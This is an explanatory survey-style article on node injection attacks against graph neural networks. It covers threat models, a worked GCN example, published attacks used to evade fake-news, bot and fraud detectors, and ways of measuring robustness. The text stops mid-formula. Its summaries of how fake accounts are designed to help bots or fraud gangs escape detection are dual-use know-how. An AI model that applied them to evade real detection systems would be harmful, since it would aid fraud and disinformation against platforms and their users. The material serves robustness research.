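# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks and the resistance of attention-based models

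## What is a node injection attack?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a network as input, such as user accounts and the follows between them, or scientific papers and their citations. It predicts something about the network's members or the network as a whole. A node injection attack adds fake members to the network, without changing anything already there, so that the model makes wrong predictions about the genuine members or the whole network. The attacker chooses the fake members' links and often their features. Many papers call this a graph injection attack.

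Node injection can be used against fake-news detectors. When a story spreads on a social platform, the retweets form a tree, with the story at the root and one node for each account that shared it. A detector uses this tree to label the story fake or real, based partly on who shared it. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked these detectors in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, using two collections of trees, one of political news and one of celebrity news. Their attacker could only add accounts to the tree, not change the story or the existing retweets. The added accounts were copies of real users from other trees, so the attack amounts to impersonating a user who retweets the story. With a budget of 2% of the edges, it could halve a detector's accuracy.

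Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, had set retweet trees aside as an infeasible target because they expected that flipping a verdict would take a great many accounts and that simple outlier checks would catch them. The first reason now looks weak, at least against a well-informed attacker. The attacker in these tests knew the detector's parameters, which few real propagandists would.

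Bot detection has the same weakness. In *My Brother Helps Me* (2023), Wang, Nie and colleagues injected new accounts to help existing bots pass as human, with no knowledge of the detector. They report a success rate above 73% on two datasets, while the detectors flagged fewer than 13% of the new accounts as bots. The low detection rate matters because an injected account is of little use if it is detected. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes the aim as adding one crafted account beside the fake account so that both escape detection.

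### Graphs, features and labels

A graph is a set of $n$ nodes and a set of edges, or links, that join pairs of them. Two tables describe it. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of $d$ numbers per node, which might record the words in a paper or summarise a user's past posts. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested an early attack on Cora, a citation network with 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 1,433 features per node.

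In node classification, the model predicts a class for each node, such as a paper's subject, usually after training on a graph where only some nodes have labels. In graph classification, it predicts one class for the whole graph, as with the retweet trees.

How a model is trained also matters to an attacker. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call node classification transductive when the training graph already includes the test nodes without their labels, and inductive when the test nodes are new to the trained model. Under transductive learning, a graph with fake nodes can easily become training data. A poisoning attack works through the training graph, while an evasion attack changes only the input to a trained model.

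### How a neighbour changes a prediction

Most GNNs work by message passing, in which each layer updates every node's representation using its current one and those of its neighbours. With each additional layer, information travels one link further, so after two layers a node's representation also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A fake node can therefore affect a victim without being directly linked to it.

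The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. Its update is

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

$H^{(k)}$ holds the representations of all nodes after $k$ layers and starts as $X$. $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node a link to itself, a self-loop, so that its own features enter the sum. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, where a node's degree is its number of links with the self-loop included. Written out for a single pair of linked nodes, the formula multiplies the message from $j$ to $i$ by

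$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}},$$

where $\tilde{d}_i$ and $\tilde{d}_j$ are the two degrees. A sender with many links therefore has a weaker voice at each of them.

For node classification, the last layer gives each node one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Graph classification also needs pooling, which merges the node representations into a single vector for the graph, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Pooling gives the attacker a second way to influence the prediction. An injected account in a retweet tree alters the representations of nearby nodes, and its own representation is also pooled.

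### A worked example

For example, a target node might have four genuine neighbours, each with nine links in total. The attacker adds one node linked only to the target. Counting self-loops, the target's degree rises from 5 to 6, each genuine neighbour has degree 10, and the injected node has degree 2. The injected node's weight is $1/\sqrt{6\times 2}=1/\sqrt{12}$, about 0.29, while each genuine neighbour's weight is $1/\sqrt{6\times 10}=1/\sqrt{60}$, about 0.13.

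| Source of the message | Degree with self-loop | Weight before the attack | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 5, then 6 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Each genuine neighbour | 10 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| The injected node | 2 | none | 0.289 |

In this example, a single-layer network sorts nodes into two classes, and its learned weights reduce each node's features to one number, positive for class A and negative for class B. The target and its genuine neighbours each have a value of +1. Before the attack, the target's score is 0.200 + 4 × 0.141, or about 0.77, so the model predicts class A.

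Adding the injected node raises the target's degree, which shrinks every weight in its neighbourhood and cuts the genuine contribution to 0.167 + 4 × 0.129, or about 0.68, even though no existing edge has changed. The injected node contributes 0.289 times its own number. If that number is −1, as for an ordinary member of class B, the score is about 0.39 and the prediction stays the same. If it is −3, the score is about −0.18 and the prediction changes to class B. The change happens once the number falls below roughly −2.4.

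One injected node with few links thus outweighs two genuine neighbours, but it still needs unusual features to change the target's classification, which is why limits on features matter so much in this literature. If the injected node had nine links like the others, its weight would drop to 0.129 and its number would have to fall below −5.3, so a fake node linked to many targets has less influence on each.

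A target's classification is harder to change when it has more neighbours. With twenty genuine neighbours of the same kind instead of four, the break-even point is about −9.2. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a typical run on Citeseer, another citation network, where accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.037 on nodes with at most five links but stayed at 1.0 on nodes with more than twenty.

The attack also works when a GCN divides by the receiver's degree alone, as some do. Under this row-wise rule, all six weights in the example equal 1/6, the injected node loses the advantage of having few links, and the break-even point moves to −5. When the 2018 experiments attacked single nodes of Cora with three fake nodes each, accuracy fell to 0.09 under this rule and to 0.08 under the symmetric one.

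Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, define a model as attackable by injection if there is some graph in which extra nodes change its prediction for an existing node. They prove that this holds for every model whose predictions depend on the edges but not on how the nodes are numbered. The proof shows only that an attack is possible, not how many nodes an attacker needs or how unusual they must look, and architectures can differ in both. In a graph attention network, for instance, the weights in the table would depend on learned comparisons of features as well as on which nodes are linked.

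### Injection and modification

The older kind of attack on GNNs is the graph modification attack, which changes the edges or features of nodes already in the graph. The difference is easy to see in the matrices. Injection produces a larger graph,

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{inj}} \end{bmatrix},$$

in which $A$ and $X$ survive intact. The attacker fills in $B$, the links between injected and genuine nodes, $C$, the links among the injected nodes, and $X_{\text{inj}}$, their features. A modification attack rewrites entries inside $A$ and $X$.

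The main argument for studying injection is that an attacker can add new nodes more easily than change links between existing ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that to change a link between two genuine members of a social network, an attacker must break into their accounts, break into the database, or persuade the members to make the change. Each of these takes effort and risks discovery, whereas anyone can register a new account. Similarly, Zou and colleagues note that nobody can easily alter the reference list of a published paper, but anyone can try to publish a fake one that cites that paper. Since the GCN above treats links as two-way, the citation carries a message back to the genuine paper.

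After creating a fake account, the attacker must also link it to the existing graph. On a platform where users can follow each other or comment on posts without permission, the attacker can create the link alone. Where friendship needs consent, a genuine user has to accept, and Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can manipulate real users into linking to the fake profiles. In most settings, injection is still easier than modification.

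Some graph modification attacks closely resemble node injection. In the 2023 fake-news attack of Wang and colleagues, the attacker controls accounts that are already in the graph and makes them share more posts. When an account with a long record of sharing real news shares the fake story, the detector is less likely to flag it. Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, build on this design by having the controlled accounts engage with related posts as well as with the target. Strictly, both attacks are modification attacks because they add edges between existing nodes. In practice, the attacker is in much the same position as one who injects nodes, since all the new edges start from accounts the attacker controls. One difference is that existing accounts already have a history, which new accounts would have to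 fake.

### From the first fake nodes to evasion attacks

A 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues claims to be the first on attacking GCNs by adding fake nodes. It appeared eleven months before the September 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues, where histories of the subject often begin. Wang's paper covered both settings that later work would separate, attacks on a trained network and attacks where the network is retrained. In an attack on 100 nodes of Cora, with fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph and about ten links each, the accuracy of a trained GCN fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When the researchers retrained the network on the altered graph, accuracy was 0.04. Fake nodes with random links and features lowered accuracy only to 0.79, so the harm came from how the nodes were designed.

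Sun and colleagues' method, NIPA (Node Injection Poisoning Attack), uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to choose the links and labels of the fake nodes one step at a time. It is a poisoning attack, so the victim model trains on the graph with the fake nodes and their false labels in it. The search is slow on large graphs. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) avoids a long search with AFGSM (Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method), which replaces the GCN with a simplified linear version and derives an approximate closed-form solution. AFGSM is also a poisoning attack, aimed at one chosen node.

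Research turned to evasion attacks, which involve no retraining of the model, with the KDD Cup 2020 data-mining contest. Entrants could add at most 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000, and had no access to the models they were attacking. Hundreds of teams submitted attacks, which did modest damage. In June 2021, Zou and colleagues introduced TDGIA, an attack method for the same setting.

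Two months later, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, limited the attack to one node with one link, as in the worked example. They optimised the node separately for each target and kept its features within limits drawn from the real data. They made a GCN misclassify 100% of nodes in a graph from the forum site Reddit, 98.6% in a network of products bought together, and 95% in Citeseer. In 2022, *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* used reinforcement learning again, for an attacker who sees only the adjacency and feature matrices.

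Researchers disagree about which setting is more realistic. Tao and colleagues favour evasion, because a poisoner has to supply labels for the fake nodes and may not know how the victim assigns them. In *GANI*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) call poisoning more realistic, and harder, because the model retrains after the attack. The answer depends largely on how the operator runs the system. The 2018 paper notes that companies tend to retrain such networks periodically, since training a new one takes time. On that schedule, a fake account is first an input to the trained model and then becomes training data at the next update, so a lasting attack would have to work in both settings.

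## What can the attacker know, change and aim at?

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows about the model and its data, and which wrong predictions count as success. Two studies can both report that a few fake nodes defeated a GNN even though they assumed attackers with very different powers.

### The formal threat model

An attacker who adds $\rho$ nodes to a graph of $n$ nodes fills in three blocks of the enlarged matrices $A'$ and $X'$: the links $B$ from injected to genuine nodes, with $\rho$ rows and $n$ columns, the links $C$ among the injected nodes, and the injected features $X_{\text{inj}}$. The attacker chooses these blocks to solve

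$$\max_{B,\,C,\,X_{\text{inj}}} \ \sum_{v\in T} \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(A',X')_v \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j B_{ij}+\sum_j C_{ij}\le \tau \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad X_{\text{inj}}\in\mathcal{X}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of target nodes, $y_v$ is the true class of node $v$, and $f_\theta$ is the model with learned weights $\theta$. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. The budget consists of the number of nodes $\rho$ and the maximum number of links per node $\tau$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of features the attacker may use.

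*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this model, with no limit on features. It counts every prediction that changes, whether or not the original was right. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) caps the total number of links instead, so the attacker can give one fake node many links and another only a few. That freedom helped the attacker little in their tests. Against one fraud detector, the misclassification rate rose from 87.3% when every injected node had the same number of links to 88.8% when the attacker could divide them unevenly.

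Even an attacker limited to one injected node with three links can attach it to Cora's 2,708 nodes in about 3.3 billion ways, not counting the choice of features. Most of these would do little harm, so the attack's success depends largely on how the attacker finds the few that work.

### Access to the model

A white-box attacker knows $\theta$ and can calculate the effect of any change. In the worked example with four genuine neighbours, this attacker could compute that the injected node's number must be below about −2.4. An attacker with score queries cannot see the weights but can try −1, watch the target's score drop from 0.77 to 0.39, and conclude that a lower number would work better. With label-only access, the same trial gives no information, because the predicted class has not changed. *PEANUT* (2026) notes that researchers have extended injection to label-only attacks on graph classifiers.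 These attacks search by repeated queries.

A surrogate attacker needs no queries, but trains a substitute model, designs the fake nodes against it, and hopes that they also fool the victim. How well this works depends on the training data. Choi and colleagues train the surrogate and the victim on the same data. *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two surrogate-based attacks, TDGIA and the text-based WTGIA, with surrogates trained on different data from the victim's, and success rates fell significantly. Even with good data, the surrogate may draw the boundary between classes in a different place from the victim, which *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) gives as a reason to attack the victim directly.

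To see how a live platform's GNN responds to a fake account, an attacker would usually have to create the account and its links. By contrast, an attacker can send an altered photograph to an image classifier without changing anything else. In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2025) assume an attacker who can observe only the model's predictions. For each node it injects, their method scores a population of candidate nodes over several generations. They call these queries lightweight. The queries do take little computation, but on a social network each new candidate would be another visible registration, unless the platform offered a way to test a hypothetical graph.

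The labels "black-box" and "white-box" don't reliably show these differences. Ma and colleagues list TDGIA as black-box, *PEANUT* calls it black-box but dependent on a surrogate, and Lyu and colleagues class it as a white-box method that can be adapted by using a surrogate. In *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026) use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the graph's structure but not the data in its nodes. They study a privacy scheme in which users add random noise to their own data before sending it to the server. Their attacker therefore gives each fake node random features and a random label, and links it to one of the nodes with the most neighbours. These nodes are hard to influence, but they pass the noise on to many others.

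### Evasion or poisoning

Timing determines which weights appear in the objective:

$$\theta_{\text{evasion}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A, X), \qquad \theta_{\text{poisoning}} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A', X'),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. An evasion attacker aims at fixed weights, while a poisoner has to predict how training will respond to every change in the fake nodes.

Poisoning can also affect more distant nodes. In a trained message-passing network with $k$ layers, an injected node can affect only the nodes within $k$ links of it. Lai and colleagues use this to limit the damage from an evasion attack. The limit disappears when the operator retrains, because the model uses the same weights for every node in the graph. A fake account that shifts those weights can change predictions about people it has no path to.

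### Targets and the distance to them

An attacker with a single target can use the whole budget on that node. For each target in PubMed, a citation network, Choi and colleagues' method MonTi injected one node with one link. This raised a GCN's misclassification rate on the targets from 24.3% to 85.3%, with another GCN as the surrogate. Many papers measure success this way, designing a new attack for each target and removing it before the next. A real attacker with many targets has to leave all the fake nodes in one graph.

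Lai and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. They study a classifier that takes a vote over randomly thinned copies of the graph, and calculate the share of its predictions that they can guarantee no permitted injection would change. With injected nodes equal to 5% of Citeseer, that share was 0% when they treated each target separately and 81.2% when the attacker had to use one graph for all targets.

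Attacks on overall accuracy, such as that of Ma and colleagues, spread the damage across the graph, so an operator who tracks accuracy may notice them. A targeted attack is harder to notice. On a graph of news articles, MonTi barely changed one detector's error rate on non-target articles, from 18.72% to 18.65%.

The attacker may also be unable to link to the target directly, for example when the target accepts no new contacts. The fake node then has to work through an intermediary. In a two-layer network, the number of two-step routes from each injected node to each genuine node is given by

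$$BA + CB.$$

The first term counts routes through a genuine neighbour, and the second counts routes through another injected node. Indirect routes are weak. In the worked example, with a second GCN layer and ignoring the non-linear step, an injected node has a weight of about 0.19 if it links directly to the target and about 0.03 if it links only to one of the target's genuine neighbours.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap in a network of fitness products, where links join items that customers often buy or view together. They injected five products per target, each with one link. The success rate against a GCN was 73.2% when the injected products could link to the target and 32.1% when they could not. In a network of history books, the rates were 25.1% and 19.3%.

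### Free features or real ones

Lai and colleagues let injected nodes have any features, which suits a guarantee because it covers the worst case. For an actual attack, this is generous to the attacker, since an injected node can then have extreme feature values that outweigh those of a target's neighbours. A common restriction keeps each feature value within the range found in the real data. This rules out extremes but still allows combinations that no genuine user has, and whether a detector could spot them is a separate problem.

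Copying features from real nodes is a stricter rule that an attacker can actually follow. Choi and colleagues tested it by giving MonTi's injected nodes the features of randomly chosen real nodes. The misclassification rate of CARE-GNN, a fraud detector, fell from 88.8% to 78.2%, still far above the 48.0% without an attack. For GAGA, another detector, it fell from 43.7% to 25.7%, close to the 21.7% without an attack. Replacing the designed links with random ones weakened the attack about as much against CARE-GNN, where the rate fell to 79.6%, but far less against GAGA, where it fell only to 39.3%.

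Copying features from random real nodes understates what the attacker can do, because some real features are far more useful than others. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked a GCN-based detector that reads posts by adding three kinds of posts to the sharing trees of political news stories. Empty posts had a success rate of 13%, and text copied from random real posts had 19%. Using a surrogate model to choose which real posts to copy raised the rate to 95%. Real users wrote all of the copied text, so a rule against unnatural content would not have stopped the attack.

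When node features come from text, the attacker controls only the words, which an encoder turns into features. Lyu and colleagues therefore have a language model write the fake product descriptions. With five nodes injected against a GCN on the book network, TDGIA reached 40.4% by setting the features directly, while readable text reached 25.1%. On the fitness network the order was reversed, with 39.0% for TDGIA and 73.2% for text. All the attackers had few labels for training a surrogate, so setting the features directly may have helped TDGIA less than it would have with more labels.

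### Fraud gangs

Choi and colleagues designed MonTi, an attack in which a gang tries to get a group of fraudulent nodes classified as honest. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels, and attacks after the model has been trained. MonTi uses a transformer, a network that compares all its inputs with one another. The transformer takes in the target nodes, some of their neighbours and placeholders for the injected nodes. It then generates the features and links of all the injected nodes at once, so that they can complement one another.

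The researchers tested three detectors designed for fraud, using a plain GCN as the surrogate. These are the misclassification rates on the gangs' nodes, before and after the attack:

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Spam reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

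An attacker who knew the victim's architecture could use a surrogate of the same type, which made the attack more effective in seven of the nine cases. On the spam reviews, though, the attack on CARE-GNN reached only 31.9% with a CARE-GNN surrogate, compared with 55.6% with a GCN surrogate.

The budgets are small relative to the graph but several times the number of nodes the gang has to protect. On the news data, the attacker injected an average of 52 articles into a graph of 16,488, about 0.3%, while the average gang in the test set had fewer than 12 articles to protect. On average, the attacker injected 25 nodes for about 5 targets in the review data, and 19 for between 5 and 6 in the insurance data. The attack's objective also doesn't account for whether the detector flags the injected nodes themselves, so a gang that files 19 false claims to protect six may gain little if the insurer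 investigates the false ones.

Posting reviews is easy, and the review site's graph is largely public, so the spam scenario meets the assumptions about access fairly well. The links are less realistic because MonTi picks each one individually. In this dataset, two reviews are linked if the same user wrote them, if they give the same product the same star rating, or if they concern the same product in the same month. A new five-star review is therefore linked to every other five-star review of that product.

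The news graph raises a similar problem. Its nodes are articles, and a link means that several users shared both. To create one, the gang needs accounts that share both the fake article and the existing one. If the same accounts share several existing articles, they also strengthen the connections among those articles, which a strict injection attack would not change. The injected articles had about 45 links each, so the gang could need a considerable number of accounts.

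For insurance, colluding doctors or agents could plausibly supply false claims. But the insurer owns the graph, and experts defined its links by unpublished rules, so a gang would need an insider to know what MonTi's attacker knows. The attack was also weakest on the insurance graph against two of the three detectors.

### Fake-news detectors of unknown design

An attacker on a social network can see who shared what but not how a detector turns those records into a graph. A detector may link users to stories, link stories with a common audience, or build a tree of shares. Zhu and colleagues designed an attack for this case. Their attacker controls some existing accounts, each of which adds one post sharing either the target story or someone else's post about it. In a sharing tree, each new post has one parent and no links to the other new posts, so every row of $B$ contains a single 1 and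 $C$ is zero.

This attack counts as node injection if the detector's graph has posts as nodes, because the attack then adds nodes. If the nodes are users and stories, the same behaviour adds an edge between two existing nodes, which makes it a graph modification attack. On fake political stories, the attack raised the error rate of a GCN-based detector from 20% to 100% on the user–story graph, from 18% to 92% on the graph of stories with common audiences, and from 26% to 98% on a sharing tree with user features. Making real stories look fake was harder on the common-audience graph, where the error rate rose only from 10% to 37%.

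This attacker's knowledge is realistic in most respects. Shares are often public, fact-checkers publish verdicts that can serve as labels, and the attacker does not need to know the detector's design or query it. The exception is that the surrogates learn from the same training stories as the detector. The number of accounts is a larger difficulty, because the budget equals the number of people who originally shared the story. For a story with 500 sharers, the attacker must control 500 accounts with believable histories. Foth and colleagues halved accuracy with 2% of the edges, but their attacker knew the detector's parameters.

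### Making a model unfair

An attacker can also harm a model without lowering its accuracy much. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, inject nodes that make a GNN treat two groups of people differently. One of their measures is the gap in statistical parity,

$$\Delta_{SP} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(\hat{y}=y \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=y \mid s=1)\big|,$$

where $s$ marks the group, such as region or gender, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. A model that assigns each class equally often in both groups scores zero.

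NIFA (Node Injection-based Fairness Attack) is a poisoning attack. It first finds the genuine nodes whose predictions are least certain, by running a GCN many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary. It then links each injected node only to uncertain nodes from one group. Messages through the fake nodes therefore stay within a group, which makes the groups easier for the model to tell apart. NIFA also adjusts the injected features to widen the gap between groups while keeping accuracy high. It retrains its surrogate model during this process.

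On a sample of Pokec, a Slovak social network, the task was to predict users' field of work. NIFA raised a GCN's parity gap between regions from 7.1% to 17.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.5%. With the same number of injected nodes, TDGIA, which is designed to lower accuracy, cut accuracy to 62.2% but reduced the parity gap to 1.7%. An operator who monitors only accuracy would catch TDGIA but probably miss NIFA. NIFA affected GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, much less, raising its gap from 4.3% to 6.2%.

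Luo and colleagues give the budget as 1% of nodes, but they mean 1% of the labelled nodes. In this sample that is about 100 fake users among 67,796, or 0.15% of the graph, which an attacker could realistically create. The fake users also need no labels, which answers one of Tao and colleagues' objections to poisoning. It would be harder to get the information that NIFA's attacker has, which is the whole graph, the labels and every user's group. Region may appear on a public profile, but other sensitive attributes often do not, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may lack both the sensitive attributes and the labels. They call this setting gray-box, although their attacker knows at least as much as the one that Choi and colleagues call black-box.

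The table compares six of these studies by what the attacker has.

| Study | Access | Goal | Timing | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Graph, some labels, surrogate trained on the victim's data | Hide a gang's nodes | Evasion | On average 19 to 52 nodes per gang, with a cap on total links |
| Zhu and colleagues | Sharing records and labels, surrogates, graph design unknown | Flip the verdict on one story | Evasion | As many new posts as the story had sharers |
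| Luo and colleagues | Graph, labels and group membership, surrogate | Widen the gap between groups | Poisoning | 1% of labelled nodes, with a fixed number of links each |
| Ma and colleagues | Graph and text, queries to the victim, no surrogate | Lower overall accuracy | Poisoning | Fixed number of nodes, with link counts drawn from the real graph |
| Lyu and colleagues | Graph and text, a few labels the victim did not train on, small surrogate | Misclassify chosen nodes | Evasion | 5, 10 or 20 nodes per target, one link each |
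| Varun and colleagues | Graph structure only | Lower overall accuracy | Poisoning | A chosen number of nodes, each linked to one hub |

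## How is the strength of an attack measured?

Some studies report how accurate a model remains under attack, others how much accuracy it loses, and others how many of the attacker's chosen targets it misclassifies. The choice of measure can change which of two models looks safer. All of these numbers depend on the attacker's budget, which researchers state in ways that are hard to compare.

### Remaining accuracy, drop and success rate

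Let $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ be the share of test predictions that are correct when the attacker has budget $b$. Clean accuracy is $\mathrm{acc}(0)$. Robust accuracy is $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ for a stated attack and budget, and the accuracy drop is $\mathrm{acc}(0)-\mathrm{acc}(b)$.

For targeted attacks, the misclassification rate is the share of targets that the model gets wrong after the attack, including any it already got wrong. The success rate leaves those out:

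$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{targets right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{targets right before the attack}}.$$

When Choi and colleagues attacked CARE-GNN on fake news, the misclassification rate rose from 48.0% to 88.4%. If no wrong prediction became right, the attack changed about 78% of the correct predictions to wrong ones (40.4 of 52.0 percentage points). Both the 88% misclassification rate and the 78% success rate describe the attack fairly, but a reader who compared one study's misclassification rate with another's success rate could wrongly conclude that one attack was stronger.

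Remaining accuracy and accuracy drop can also disagree, as these invented figures for two models show:

| Budget (share of edges) | Model A accuracy | Model A drop | Model B accuracy | Model B drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | 75% | – |
| 1% | 70% | 20 points | 65% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50% | 40 points | 58% | 17 points |

At a budget of 1%, model B has the smaller drop in accuracy, but model A still classifies more nodes correctly, so A is the better choice for an operator who expects an attack of that size. At 2%, B has both the smaller drop and the higher accuracy. B's drop at 1% is smaller partly because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. A model that gave every node the same class would have no drop at all, so the drop is more informative when the two models start from nearly the same clean accuracy.

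The choice of targets also matters, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-tested seven attacks and eight defences in more than 453,000 experiments, all with edge changes and no injected nodes. They point out that many studies copy their method of choosing targets from Nettack, an edge-changing attack from 2018. These studies target the ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, the ten it barely gets right, and twenty at random. This selection can include few well-connected nodes, which makes attacks look stronger. Ngo and colleagues instead use fifty targets, with ten chosen for having the most links and ten for having the fewest. The model classifies all fifty correctly before the attack, so the misclassification rate and the success rate are the same in their evasion tests.

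### Accuracy against budget

In the invented example, the two models' accuracies cross at a budget of about 1.4%. The main reason to plot accuracy against budget is that testing only one budget would not reveal this crossing.

Which of two attacks looks stronger can also depend on the budget. Ma and colleagues tested their text-based attack on Cora at five budgets, and accuracy fell from 74.0% at the smallest to 62.0% at the largest. They also tested a version without PageRank, a standard score of how central a node is. The full attack was stronger at three budgets and the reduced version at the other two. At the second budget, the reduced version left accuracy at 70.9% and the full attack at 71.1%. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the reduced version is better there, but results from this budget alone would give no reason to keep PageRank.

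An attack with a larger budget sometimes does less damage. *PEANUT*, for example, reports that its attack became more effective with a larger budget in most cases, but not all. Where the budget is only a maximum, this reflects a poor search, because the attacker could have left part of the budget unused. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, correct for this by counting every attack found at a smaller budget as an attempt at the larger one. They take the most damaging attempt at each budget, so the measured damage never falls as the budget grows.

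They summarise the curve by the area under it, which doesn't depend on choosing one budget. For attacks on a whole graph, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows to unreasonable sizes, so the area needs a sensible stopping point. They stop where the model becomes no better than one that ignores the graph:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\, db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy curve, $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that reads only the node features, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two meet. Beyond that budget, the operator would do better to ignore the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the result so that 0% matches the feature-only network and 100% is perfect accuracy throughout. A model that gains robustness by giving up a lot of clean accuracy scores poorly, because its curve starts low.

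### Why budgets are hard to compare

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* sets separate limits on injected nodes, their links and their features, because a few injected nodes can still link to many genuine ones, and a node with few links can still have extreme features. The link limit includes the compulsory link to the target, so an attacker limited to three links can place only two freely.

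The *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, a public test that Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) built for comparing attacks and defences, gives a budget that is easy to convert. On its version of Cora, which has 2,680 nodes and 5,148 edges, an attack on the full set of test nodes may inject 60 nodes with 20 links each. The same budget can be written in several ways:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Injected nodes | 60 |
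| Injected nodes as a share of existing nodes | 2.2% |
| Links per injected node | Up to 20 |
| Total new links | Up to 1,200 |
| New links as a share of existing edges | 23.3% |

The total assumes that every link goes to a genuine node, because a link between two injected nodes counts toward the 20-link limit of both. Genuine nodes in this graph have 3.8 links on average, so an injected node with all 20 has about five times as many.

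The size of Zheng and colleagues' attack on their Cora graph depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. It adds about 2% to the number of nodes but almost a quarter to the number of edges. In Foth and colleagues' attack on retweet trees, each added account brings exactly one link, so 2% of the edges is also about 2% of the accounts. Relative to graph size, the two budgets are nearly equal in nodes but differ by a factor of more than ten in links. A limit of 2% of the edges on Cora would have allowed the attacker 103 links, enough for only five nodes with 20 links each.

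An attack's strength also depends on the size of the graph. The benchmark's largest graph, a citation network called grb-aminer, has 659,574 nodes and about 2.9 million edges. Sixty injected nodes with 20 links each would equal 0.009% of its nodes and 0.04% of its edges. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage keeps the task equally hard across graphs.

For attacks on single nodes, it is often fairest to set the budget relative to the target's number of links. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edge changes needed to change a node's predicted class is usually proportional to how many links it has. They let the attacker change up to twice as many edges as the target had. In the worked example, the target had four neighbours, so the single injected link was a budget of 25%. With twenty neighbours, it would have been 5%.

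### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

The benchmark has separate rules for injection, which set the same conditions for all attacks and defences. The attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but doesn't know the model or its defence and can make only a limited number of queries. All attacks are evasion attacks. Zheng and colleagues chose an inductive setting, partly to fix a flaw in the KDD Cup 2020 contest, where the defender had the test nodes during training and so could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones as new.

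The rules limit injected nodes and links and keep injected features within a fixed range. The benchmark includes five graphs, seven standard models, including GAT, and five injection attacks. One of the attacks is TDGIA, which several of the benchmark's developers also designed, and another injects nodes at random.

To vary the difficulty, Zheng and colleagues rank the nodes by their number of links and discard the top and bottom 5%. From the rest they draw easy, medium and hard test groups, with the fewest links per node in the easy group. The full group combines all three. Separate results for each group can show whether an attack does well on the full group mainly by succeeding on the easy nodes.

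Each defence gets three scores. The first is its average accuracy over all attacks, and the second is its average over the three attacks that hurt it most. The weighted score sorts the accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and computes

$$s_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}.$$

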